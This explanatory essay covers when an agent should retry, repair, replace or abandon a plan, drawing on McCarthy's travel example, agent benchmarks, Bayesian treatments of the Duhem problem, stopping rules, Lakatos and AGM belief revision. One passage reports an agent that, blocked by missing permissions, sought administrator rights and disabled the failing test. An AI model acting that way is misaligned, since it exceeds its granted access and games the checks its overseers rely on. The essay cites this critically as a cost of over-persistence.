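# Obstacles and Refutations: How an Agent Should Respond to Evidence Against Its Plan

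## The decision an agent faces when its plan meets a setback

In philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that acts to bring about some state of affairs, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. Agents that pursue a goal for any length of time usually work from a plan, and most plans eventually run into something the planner did not expect. The agent must then choose whether to try the same step again, alter the plan, look for a different plan, or give up the goal. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied this choice, each with their own vocabulary.

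A story in John McCarthy's *Situation Calculus with Concurrent Events and Narrative* (2001) illustrates the choice. A traveller called Junior sets out from Glasgow for Moscow by way of London, with a ticket for each flight. In one version, he takes both flights and arrives. In the other, he loses the second ticket in London and has too little cash for a new one. He telegraphs his father in New York, who sells one of the blocks he has been stacking and sends the fare. Junior then buys another ticket and reaches Moscow.

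Adding one sentence to the story, that Junior loses his ticket, means one can no longer conclude that he will reach Moscow by flying through London. One can still conclude that a longer plan, which includes buying a ticket, will get him there. McCarthy took the story from his unpublished 1992 manuscript on unexpected obstacles, whose formulas he later described as partly wrong. The 2001 paper is also a draft with tentative logic, but the story doesn't depend on that logic.

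The following terms have fixed meanings from here on:

- A *goal* is the state of affairs the agent is trying to bring about. Junior's goal is to be in Moscow.
- A *plan* is the steps by which the agent expects to reach the goal, with the assumptions they rest on. Junior's plan is two flights, and it assumes among other things that he will still have his ticket in London.
- A *setback* is any observation that counts against the plan, before anyone has decided what it shows.
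- An *obstacle* is a setback that leaves the goal attainable and worth pursuing, so that a retry or a changed plan is the right response.
- A *refutation of the plan* is evidence that this plan cannot work, though another might.
- A *refutation of the goal* is evidence that no available means will reach the goal, or that the goal is not worth reaching.

### One journey, five surprises

The only setback in McCarthy's story is the lost ticket, but many other things could go wrong for Junior in London. Suppose we add that he is on his way to a meeting and has to get his second ticket from a machine at the airport.

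| What happens in London | What still stands | What Junior should do |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket machine fails once | The goal and the whole plan | Try the machine again |
| Junior loses the ticket | The goal and most of the plan | Buy another ticket, then fly as planned |
| The airport in Moscow closes for a week | The goal | Find a new route, such as a flight to another city and then a train |
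| The consulate refuses him a visa | Nothing he can act on by himself | Give up going, or turn to someone who can change the decision |
| His host cancels the meeting | The plan, which would still get him to Moscow | Go home |

Junior's responses range from retrying, which leaves the plan unchanged, to dropping the goal. Buying another ticket is plan repair, in which he changes his existing plan so that it works again. The closed airport forces him to make a new plan, and after the visa refusal or the cancelled meeting he should drop the goal.

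The machine, the lost ticket and the closed airport are all obstacles, because Junior can still get to Moscow and still has a reason to. The closed airport is also a refutation of his plan. A setback can be both, because "obstacle" concerns the goal and "refutation" concerns a particular plan for reaching it. The lost ticket is a borderline case of refutation. The plan as written cannot work without a ticket, but one extra step repairs it, and the difference between repairing a plan and replacing it is a matter of degree.

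The cancelled meeting is also unusual because no step of the plan has failed. The flights are on time and Junior has his ticket. If he watched only for problems with his own steps, he would still fly to Moscow and find no meeting to attend.

How much a setback refutes also depends on what we count as the goal. If Junior's real aim is to hold the meeting, the whole trip is only a plan for doing so, and the refused visa refutes only that plan. He could hold the meeting by telephone. Software engineers who work out what a new system is for have a routine for moving between larger and smaller goals. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000) find a goal's subgoals by asking how to achieve it, and the larger goal behind it by asking why anyone wants it.

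Their method also includes responses between making a new plan and giving up. One is to weaken the goal. A scientific journal that expects every review back within four weeks will sometimes miss that ideal, and it can settle for less. Similarly, Junior could arrive a day late. Another response is to give the job to a different agent, such as a colleague who already has a visa and could go in Junior's place. Whether a late arrival or a substitute counts as success depends on why Junior was going.

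Van Lamsweerde and Letier use "obstacle" in a stricter sense than the one above. They call a condition O an obstacle to a goal G if O is consistent with what is known about the domain and, together with that knowledge, implies that G fails. In this sense, the lost ticket is not an obstacle to being in Moscow, because Junior can buy another, but the refused visa is. Under the definitions used here, the refused visa refutes the goal.

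### Why the surprise alone seldom settles which case holds

Suppose the machine displays "Transaction failed". Junior's plan assumed that the machine works, that its line to the bank is up, that his card has money on it and that seats remain on the flight. Call these assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. He believed that if all of them held, a ticket would come out. No ticket came out, so at least one of them is false, and logic alone goes no further. If the line dropped for a moment, he should try again. If the flight is full, he can stand there all day. (How to share out the blame among such background beliefs, or auxiliary assumptions, is a question for probability theory.)

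Listing more assumptions helps only so far, because an agent can't tell from the list alone whether it is complete. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give an example from a real aircraft incident, where the goal was for a plane moving on the runway to be able to use reverse thrust. The design assumed that a plane moving on the runway has its wheels turning. That assumption can fail if the wheels are not out, if they are blocked, or if the plane is aquaplaning. To know that there are no other ways it can fail, one must also know that wheels which are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning always turn, which is a further fact about the world. Junior is in the same position when he has checked his card, the line and the seats, and the machine still refuses him.

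Some systems are designed so that their error messages indicate whether to retry or stop. A mail server that cannot take a message replies with a three-digit code and some words. In the Internet Engineering Task Force's July 2025 draft of the internet's mail standard, the words "mailbox unavailable" appear under two codes. Code 450 is temporary and covers, for instance, a busy mailbox. Code 550 is permanent and covers a mailbox that does not exist. Because the same words can accompany either code, the standard requires a sending program to be able to decide from the first digit alone. After a temporary fault, a server that has accepted a message should retry only a reasonable number of times before notifying the sender that delivery failed.

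Ticket machines and consulates attach no such digit, and neither do many of the tools that software agents built on language models use. *I-PTC* (2026) describes a test in which an agent's first request for a payment history fails with an internal error and the next one succeeds. Neither the prompt nor the tool's documentation mentions the fault, so the agent must work out from the error message alone that it should retry.

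In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) sort failed tool calls by the response each needs. If a server is briefly unavailable, the agent should repeat the call. If an edit fails because a required field is empty, it should correct the call. If a service requires a credential the agent lacks, it should stop and tell the user. They label the fourth class ambiguous. When a file is missing, for example, the agent may have the wrong path, need a different command, or be able only to report the problem, and the error text is the same in each case.

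One obvious remedy is to try again, which also tests whether the fault was temporary. Retrying carries little risk if a ticket machine failed before taking any money. But if the machine froze after Junior put in his card, a second attempt may buy him a second seat. Woo and colleagues make the same point about software, where a timeout does not prove that the operation failed, and blind retries can carry out the same change twice.

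More often the agent needs several observations together. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built programming tasks in which they deliberately break something in the agent's working environment. They had to decide when an agent has seen enough to know that it is stuck, and they do not count the first error as enough. If a program fails because a software package is missing, the evidence is sufficient only once an attempt to install or download the package has failed too. Similarly, Junior would ask at the airline's desk before deciding that he cannot fly.

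### The two errors and what they cost

*Over-persistence* is continuing after the evidence shows that continuing cannot succeed or is not worthwhile. *Premature abandonment* is stopping before the evidence justifies it, when a retry or another route would have worked. Both definitions depend on the evidence the agent has at the time. Junior's second attempt at a dead machine is not an error if he had good reason to think the fault was temporary, but his fortieth attempt probably is.

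Over-persistence uses up time and money, and it can also lead an agent to do things it shouldn't. In one run that Chen and colleagues report, an agent had to fix a bug in a folder it had no permission to change. By its fifth step, it had enough evidence to conclude that only someone with higher privileges could restore access. It still went on to seek administrator rights and to disable the failing test, and it stopped only when its budget ran out.

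An agent can also carry on too long after it has succeeded. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares versions of a command-line agent trained with shorter and longer horizons. The version with the longest horizon was the most persistent at recovering from trouble. But on a simple web-scraping task, it often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then either corrected it repeatedly or broke the script. On another easy task, it succeeded in three of eight attempts, against five of eight for a version with half the horizon, and its runs were nearly twice as long. Two successes in eight attempts is a small difference, but the difference in the agents' habits is easier to believe because it also appears across the tasks as a whole, where 89 percent of the shorter-horizon version's successful runs finished within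 20 rounds, against 81 percent of the longest-horizon version's.

An agent that gives up too early loses the value of the goal, minus the resources it would still have used to reach it. If it hands the task to a person, that person has to deal with a fault that a second attempt would have cleared. Giving up too early is also harder to notice than persisting too long. A traveller who stands at a broken ticket machine all afternoon finds out that he was wrong to wait, but one who goes home after the first failure may never learn that the next attempt would have produced a ticket.

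Stopping early is different from abandoning a goal too soon. According to *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), 65.6 percent of agents' runs on the AutoLab benchmark ended because the agent stopped, typically with about two thirds of its budget unused. The agents tended to stop just after submitting work. They may well have missed possible improvements, but they did not stop because of a setback.

An agent can easily eliminate one of the two errors, giving up too soon or persisting too long, but doing so makes the other as large as possible. Suppose that 100 travellers each see the ticket machine fail once. For 70 of them the fault is temporary, and each further attempt has an even chance of working. For the other 30 the machine is permanently broken. If everyone quits at the first failure, 70 people give up on a machine that would have worked for them. If nobody ever quits, all 70 get their tickets,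 but the other 30 keep trying until they miss the flight. With a limit of three retries, about 9 of the 70 go without a ticket (70 × ½ × ½ × ½), and the other 30 make a total of 90 useless attempts. With six retries, only about 1 of the 70 goes without a ticket, but the useless attempts rise to 180.

The best limit depends on how much Junior loses with each failed attempt, how much the ticket is worth, and how many faults are temporary rather than permanent, and Junior can't see any of this on the machine's screen. Chen and colleagues designed their tasks so that an agent scores poorly if it always calls for human help at the first error, because it fails the tasks where a retry would have worked. An agent that never calls for help also scores poorly, because some tasks can't be completed without it.

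The two errors can also occur together, at different levels. If Junior stays at the dead machine until his flight has left and then goes home, he has persisted too long with one step and given up too soon on getting to Moscow. If he had left the machine earlier, he could have bought a ticket at the desk. So advice to "persist" or to "know when to quit" is incomplete unless it specifies whether it applies to the step, the plan or the goal.

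### What theory, simulation and experiment can each contribute

Theorists can work out what an agent ought to do once someone has stated its beliefs, its options and the downsides of each. They can also sometimes prove that no plan will reach a goal, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one. McCarthy listed "being able to prove that a person cannot accomplish something" among the things his draft had not yet treated. Theory cannot supply the numbers, so someone still has to estimate, for example, how often a broken ticket machine starts working again.

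In a simulated world, the researcher sets those numbers, can run one agent with many different stopping rules, and knows in every case whether persisting would have been worthwhile. The results hold for worlds like the simulated one, which may be much simpler than an airport.

Studies show which way people's judgement leans when they already have money, effort or pride at stake. But outside the laboratory, there is usually no way to tell what would have happened if a person who quit had carried on.

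Tests of software agents share some of the strengths of both simulations and human studies. The experimenter plants the fault, so they know whether it is temporary or permanent, and they can read every step the agent took. Woo and colleagues can also replay the same failure exactly and change only the way the agent receives the error message. The weakness of these tests is that someone has to decide in advance what evidence is enough and which response is right, and two sensible people might disagree about this for a missing file or a refused visa.

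## How much a setback should lower confidence, and when to stop

When the ticket machine fails, Junior can deduce only that at least one of the assumptions behind his plan is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century, and philosophers call it the Duhem problem. To get a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist must add other theories, including theories of how the measuring instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the added theories is wrong, "but the experiment does not designate which one should be changed", as Duhem wrote (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

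One of Duhem's examples was the theory that light consists of fast particles. It implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault's experiment showed the opposite. Duhem thought the result refuted the theory as a whole but didn't show which part was wrong. Physicists could have kept the particles and changed their assumptions about how water acts on them.

In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all beliefs. Someone who expects to see brick houses on Elm Street and sees none can give up the belief about the houses, decide they are on another street, or even decide they are hallucinating. Quine thought some of these responses were more sensible than others, and that people tend to make the smallest change they can, to the beliefs they hold least centrally.

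That tendency can turn out well or badly. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the discrepancy remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

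### Sharing out the blame

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, have a method for deciding how much to lower confidence in each assumption. Suppose the central idea of Junior's plan, H, is that the machine can sell him a ticket if his card works. The auxiliary assumption, A, is that his card will work abroad. He gives H a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and he thinks the two are independent. If both are true, the sale goes through. Otherwise, the machine shows "Transaction failed" half the time and a blank screen the other half. He sees "Transaction failed".

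| Can the machine sell? | Will the card pay? | Probability before | Chance of the message | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| No | Yes | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| No | No | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two entries before it, divided by the sum of these products, 0.23. Junior's confidence in the machine falls from 0.9 to 0.78, and his confidence in the card falls from 0.6 to 0.13, so he should mostly suspect the card.

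In this example the message is equally likely whatever has gone wrong, so Junior learns from it only that H and A are not both true. Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), tried to isolate this part of a setback's effect. If it is the whole effect and the assumptions are independent, the less probable assumption always loses the larger share of its probability. Setbacks usually also give some clue to their cause, however. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that treating this part as the whole effect is a much stronger simplification than it looks and leaves out too much of Duhem's problem.

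A case from astronomy shows how much such a clue can matter. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, returned to an episode he had first analysed in 1979. Astronomers knew the moon appeared to be speeding up very slowly over the centuries. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this, and scientists celebrated. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, which meant the same observation now conflicted with the theory. Scientists saw this as only a minor embarrassment, so they kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction, and anything else that might change the earth's rotation, was too small to matter.

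Dorling thought they were reasonable. He gave the theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6, the same as Junior's. But he estimated that only about 2 percent of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by how seriously scientists took them, could have produced such an effect. So given the auxiliary, the observation was very surprising even if Newton was wrong. On these figures, the theory's probability falls only to 0.897, while the auxiliary's falls to 0.003. Junior would get the same result if a faulty machine almost always went blank and showed "Transaction failed" for a good card only one time in a hundred.

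Dorling also denied that the less probable assumption always loses the most probability. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, his method lowers the theory only to 0.56 but the auxiliary to 0.067. If every possible fault made the observation equally likely, as in Junior's table, the theory would fall to 0.13. So two agents with the same initial beliefs can be right to react very differently to a setback, if one of them has reason to think that a wrong plan would have failed in some other way.

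The same reasoning can count heavily against the central idea. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Many rival theories predicted a rise, so when living standards rose, the evidence damaged Marx's theory, however its defenders explained the result. An agent that wants to blame a broken tool for a setback should first ask how likely the setback would have been if the tool worked and the plan's central idea was wrong.

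### Testing the assumption under suspicion

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, does not think any of this solves the problem. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Mayo (1996) calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem, because one can choose the probabilities that produce the desired answer. Scientists who swapped the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis throughout the calculation would reach the opposite conclusion with the same arithmetic. Mayo also doubts the 0.9 probability given to Newton's theory, which leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody had thought of yet.

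Mayo distinguishes having positive grounds to blame an auxiliary from being unable to rule out that it is at fault. Dorling gives the auxiliary a probability of 0.003, treating it as almost certainly false. Mayo thinks the failed prediction showed, at best, that nobody had tested the auxiliary well enough to blame the theory. Scientists who want to blame tidal friction must find evidence of it.

Junior can do the equivalent by buying a coffee with his card. If the payment is declined, a bad card explains the message, and his confidence in the machine returns to its original 0.9. If the payment goes through, his confidence in the machine falls to zero, because a good card and a working machine could not have produced the message. His confidence of 0.78 before buying the coffee was the average of 0.9 and zero, weighted by how likely each outcome was.

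Dorling's figures, which show a much smaller drop in confidence, have the same weakness. The probability of Newton's theory was still 0.897 after the setback, but it too would have fallen to zero if anyone had shown that tidal friction and the other influences were negligible. An agent can keep calling a setback an obstacle as long as it blames an auxiliary assumption it has not tested. If it tests the assumption and finds nothing wrong, the setback becomes a refutation of the plan.

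Few checks are perfect. Junior's bank, for example, might allow a small payment for coffee but block a large one for a flight. Suppose the coffee test is right about the card nine times in ten. A successful payment then raises his confidence in the card from 0.13 to 0.57 and lowers his confidence in the machine to 0.38. He should call the bank before he gives up on the machine.

Mayo seems right that calculating which assumption is probably to blame cannot replace a test. But an agent with five suspect assumptions and time to test only one needs some idea of which is most likely to be false and how much effort each test would take. This use of probability does not depend on whether Dorling got the history right. Hartmann (2024) doubts that Dorling's reconstruction would have impressed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, but defends Bayesian methods as an aid to scientific reasoning.

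Protecting a plan by blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes reasonable, although psychologists commonly count it among the flaws of human reasoning, as Gershman (2019) notes. Astronomers found Neptune by blaming an unseen planet for errors in the predicted orbit of Uranus and then looking for that planet.

### When another attempt is no longer worth its cost

Sometimes the agent has no way to test the suspect assumption and can only try again. Suppose there is a probability p that the plan can work at all. If it can, each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. If it can't, every try fails. After n failures in a row, the probability that the plan can work is

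bₙ = p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p].

The numerator is the chance that the plan can work but has failed n times. The denominator adds the chance that it could never have worked. Each failure multiplies the odds that the plan can work by 1 − q.

The next try succeeds with probability bₙq. If success is worth V and each try costs c, the agent should continue while bₙqV is greater than c. As an example, suppose p = 0.8, q = 0.3 and c = 0.06V.

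| Failures so far | Probability that the plan can work | Probability that the next try succeeds | Worth a cost of 0.06? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.240 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.199 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.147 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.096 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.074 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.056 | No |

The agent stops after the eighth failure. The plan still has almost one chance in five of being workable, so the agent has not refuted it. About 6 percent of workable plans fail eight times in a row. An agent that drops one of these has been unlucky, but it has not abandoned the plan prematurely.

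What the agent has already spent appears nowhere in the rule. The eight failures count only because of what they show about the plan.

If the prize doubles in value, the agent should continue until the eleventh failure. If q doubles to 0.6, it should stop after the fourth. The agent should give up sooner on a plan that ought to succeed more often than not, because four failures are then strong evidence that the plan cannot work at all.

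No policy does better here than looking only one try ahead, though that would be short-sighted in many other problems. Each failure lowers the agent's belief, so each further try is worth less than the one before but takes the same resources. Once a single try isn't worth the resources it takes, no later try will be either, so no series of further tries can be worthwhile. Until then, trying once more and then stopping is better than stopping now.

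The argument fails when each failure raises the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Suppose Junior thinks there is an 80 percent chance that his lost ticket is in one of the ten pockets of his luggage, with each pocket equally likely. The first pocket has only an 8 percent chance of holding it. If he finds nine pockets empty, the probability that the ticket is in his luggage falls to 29 percent, but the tenth pocket is then the only place in the luggage it could be, so its chance has risen to 29 percent. If searching a pocket takes effort worth a tenth of the ticket's value, he would not open even the first pocket under the one-step rule. Yet a full search is worthwhile, because he would open 6.4 pockets on average, with effort worth 0.64 of the ticket's value, for a 0.80 chance of finding it.

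### Unknown odds and other options

Now suppose Junior doesn't know how often a working machine succeeds, and treats every success rate q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each failure then lowers both his belief that the machine can work and his estimate of how often it would succeed if it can. With the other figures unchanged, he should stop after the fifth failure. At that point he still gives the machine a 40 percent chance of being able to work, but expects that if it can, it will succeed about one time in seven.

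If Junior had known that q was 0.5, the average of the values he considers, he would also have stopped after the fifth failure, but by then he would have given the machine only an 11 percent chance of working. He would have had good reason to tell the next person in the queue that it was broken. Since he doesn't know q, he can say only that it wasn't worth more of his time.

If Junior passes through the airport every month, an attempt can also be worth more than its chance of producing a ticket today, because if it succeeds, he learns that he can use the machine on later trips. He may then be right to make an attempt that the one-step rule rejects.

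An agent should give up on a plan sooner when it has an alternative. Suppose the airline's desk is certain to sell Junior a ticket, but a surcharge makes this worth only 70 percent as much to him as getting one from the machine. Success at the machine then gains him only the other 30 percent, so he should keep trying only while bₙq × 0.3V is greater than c. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3 again, he should switch to the desk after the second failure, instead of giving up after the eighth. If stopping has bad consequences, an agent should keep trying for longer. Some planning programs include these consequences as a fixed penalty for giving up.

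If the alternatives are also uncertain, one success is enough, and each failure lowers the chances of the option that failed, Junior should always make the attempt with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. Junior may therefore leave the machine for a second one, then return to the first after failures on the second make the first look better by comparison.

### What a long wait shows

Many plans involve waiting instead of trying repeatedly. Junior, for example, might be waiting for the machine to restart. Whether a long wait should make him more or less hopeful depends on how restart times are distributed. In each of the following cases, the average restart takes 15 minutes.

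| How the machine restarts | Expected wait at the start | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician comes at some point in the next 30 minutes, every moment being equally likely | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| The fault has the same chance of clearing in every minute | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Half of faults clear in about 2 minutes on average, and half in about 28 | 15 minutes | About 28 minutes | 28 minutes |

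If a technician is on the way, Junior has more reason to stay after 20 minutes than he had at the beginning. If the fault clears at random, he can't judge from the time he has waited how much longer it will take. With the mixture of quick and slow faults, after ten minutes without a restart the fault is almost certainly a slow one.

An observer who saw only that Junior had waited for 20 minutes could not tell whether he was persisting too long. If he sat down intending to wait and left ten minutes later, that would not prove he lacked willpower. When some faults clear quickly and others slowly, leaving after a short wait can be the best plan from the start, because only a quick restart is worth waiting for. The psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable have tested in experiments whether people adjust their patience to such differences.

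A long wait can also be a refutation if Junior knows the distribution of waiting times. If technicians always arrive within 30 minutes and none has come after 31, he should conclude that nobody is coming. With faults that clear at random, he never reaches such a point and can only gradually become more doubtful that the fault is temporary.

### Whether the repairs predict anything new

The repeated-failure rule assumes that the agent keeps trying the same plan. In practice, agents usually change something after a failure. Even after eight failures, the latest repaired version has not failed yet, so an agent that makes a small repair each time can get around any limit and continue forever.

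Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, proposed a way to judge a series of repairs. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he argued that a refutation is not enough reason by itself to discard a theory, because every theory faces known counterexamples from the beginning. One of his examples is the chemist William Prout's hypothesis that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight of 35.5 seemed to refute it. But the refutation depended on the assumption that chemists' purification methods produced a single pure substance, and Prout's idea survived in the end.

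Lakatos judged repairs to a theory by what they add. A series of theories is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts something the previous one did not. It is also empirically progressive if some of these new predictions turn out to be true. Lakatos called a series that fails to progress degenerating. When astronomers added an eighth planet to save Newton's theory, they predicted where it would be in the sky, and observers found it. Their later prediction of another planet, Vulcan, was also new, but it turned out to be false.

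The test carries over to plans quite well. Suppose a software agent's program crashes, and the agent blames an outdated library. It can then predict that the library's version number will be old and that other programs using it will crash too, and check both before running its own program again. If it instead tells the program to ignore the error, the message goes away, but the agent has predicted nothing. A few such repairs in a row are a reason to doubt the plan, even if each one is technically a new attempt.

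Lakatos also wrote that scientists should not eliminate a theory until they have accepted a better one. An agent can't always follow that advice, because a bad plan may be worse than doing nothing. Lakatos may not have meant it as a universal rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism, which he considered degenerating, even if no progressive rival existed.

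The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that Lakatos's test can't be used to decide when to quit. A series of repairs that looks degenerating may be about to recover, so the test can guide that decision only with a time limit. But whatever the limit, one can still ask, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

Degenerating research programmes do sometimes recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in intelligence scores were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later the discovery of the Flynn effect reversed their positions by showing large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain.

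Lakatos replied to such objections by distinguishing appraisal from advice. He held that a philosopher can judge how a research programme is doing without telling scientists to abandon it, and that scientists may keep working on it if they admit its failures. Feyerabend answered that a standard that never forbids anything is hard to distinguish from no standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes the dilemma as an open problem for Lakatos's theory.

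An agent with a limited goal can decide when to stop more easily than a scientific community can. If asked "why not wait a little longer?", Junior can answer that the likely gain from another attempt is too small to justify it, because he knows roughly what a ticket is worth to him and how often machines recover. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of what the next ten years of a research programme are worth.

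If each of his last four explanations for the machine's behaviour made a false prediction, that is evidence that he doesn't understand the machine well. He should therefore give his fifth explanation a lower probability before he tests it.

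## Logical theories of which beliefs and goals to give up

Junior can use probabilities to lower his confidence in a belief by degrees. But agents also hold beliefs as plain statements, such as "my ticket is valid", which they either accept or don't. When new information contradicts several of these beliefs taken together, the agent has to choose which to give up.

The standard theory of this choice is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set*, K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from its members. No real agent works out all the consequences of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what the agent is committed to believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways to change K:

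- *Expansion*, K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that now follows, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, and enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes enough other sentences to keep the result consistent.

The *Levi identity* defines revision in terms of the other two operations: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The agent first gives up the belief that p is false, then adds p. In the standard version of the theory, revision obeys six postulates, in which Cn(X) is the set of logical consequences of X.

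| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The new belief set contains all its own consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond p and what follows from it and the old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing, the agent simply adds it |
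| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | New information that makes sense never leaves the agent with a contradiction |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | The wording of the information makes no difference |

### A refusal at the gate

Suppose an airline employee in London refuses to let Junior board. Junior believed that his ticket was valid (t) and that if it was valid, he would board (t → b), so he also believed that he would board (b). Now he has to accept that he won't board (¬b), so he can't keep both t and t → b.

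| What he gives up | What he now believes | What he should do |
|---|---|---|
| t | His ticket is invalid, but a valid one would get him on board | Have the ticket corrected and keep the plan |
| t → b | His ticket is valid and doesn't get him on board | Drop this plan and look for another route |
| Both | Only that he isn't boarding | Ask why |

All three results satisfy all six postulates. Inclusion and Vacuity are meant to limit how much an agent changes its beliefs, but they don't restrict the result when the new information contradicts K. K + ¬b is then inconsistent. Everything follows from a contradiction, so K + ¬b contains every sentence, including all those in any possible result.

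The postulates would let Junior stop believing that Moscow is in Russia. They require only that he end up with some set of possible situations in which he doesn't board, and they don't restrict what else is true in those situations. One remedy is to store a *belief base*, a shorter list of the beliefs he holds in their own right. If the list is t, t → b and "Moscow is in Russia", the usual method of contraction removes t or t → b or both, and keeps the belief about Moscow.

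A belief base can also record why the agent believes something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs, while Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her to vote against it. Similarly, if an agent stores "the flight leaves from gate 12" without recording where it learned this, it can't tell whether to doubt the gate number when the airport's website turns out to be wrong about something else.

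### The ordering that decides

To choose between the permitted results, Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, or how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. Laws of nature explain more than single facts do, so the agent should generally keep the laws.

The ranking has to meet logical conditions. For example, if q follows from p, q must be at least as entrenched as p. When an agent gives up a belief p that is not a logical truth, it keeps another belief q if and only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p.

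For Junior, this rule means comparing t → b with t ∨ b, because the two together are equivalent to b. The sentence t → b is false only if he has a valid ticket and can't board. The sentence t ∨ b is false only if his ticket is invalid and he can't board. He therefore has to decide which of these situations he would have found harder to believe beforehand. If it is the one with the valid ticket, he keeps t → b and concludes that his ticket is invalid. If it is the one with the invalid ticket, perhaps because he knows that this airline regularly overbooks its flights, he should keep t and look for another flight. If he finds the two equally hard to believe, he gives up both t and t → b.

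So the ordering determines whether the refusal is a problem with one ticket or a refutation of the plan. Junior has to supply the ordering himself, just as he had to supply the probabilities in the Bayesian calculation. If he followed Gärdenfors's preference for laws over single facts, he would usually keep the plan's central idea and give up an auxiliary assumption.

*Plan-belief Revision in Jason* (Jensen and Villadsen, 2015) describes a software agent that can revise its plans as well as its beliefs. In one example, the agent uses a plan to draw a conclusion from an observation, then learns that the conclusion is false. It deletes the observation if built-in plans rank above observations, and the plan if observations rank higher. An agent that always trusted its plans over its observations could never find out that a plan is wrong. For a treasure-hunting agent, Jensen and Villadsen rank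 observations highest, followed by the agent's own notes, its built-in plans and what other agents have told it. But they write that it is hard to say when one ranking is better than another, because that depends on how reliable the plans and the other agents are.

The Success postulate is also controversial, because people sometimes have good reason to reject new information. In Makinson's *screened revision*, the agent has core beliefs that nothing can remove, and it rejects whatever contradicts them. This protects Junior from a passer-by who insists that Moscow doesn't exist. But if his core beliefs include "my plan will work", no setback can refute the plan.

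### Was the plan always wrong, or has the world changed?

AGM suits an agent that learns more about a world that stays the same. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued that an agent needs a different operation, which they called *update*, when the world changes.

Suppose a notice at the airport says that exactly one of two ticket machines is working, but not which. Junior then learns that machine 1 works. If this tells him more about the situation the notice described, he should revise his beliefs and conclude that machine 2 is broken. But if he learns it because a technician has just been to machine 1 and left it working, he should update. Machine 1 may have been the working one all along, in which case machine 2 is broken, or machine 2 may have been the working one, in which case both now work. So he can't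 tell whether machine 2 works, even though he learned the same sentence, "machine 1 works", in both cases.

In revision, the agent selects the situations that make the new sentence true and are closest to its old beliefs as a whole. In update, it takes each situation it thought possible, works out how that situation would have changed to make the sentence true, and keeps all the resulting situations.

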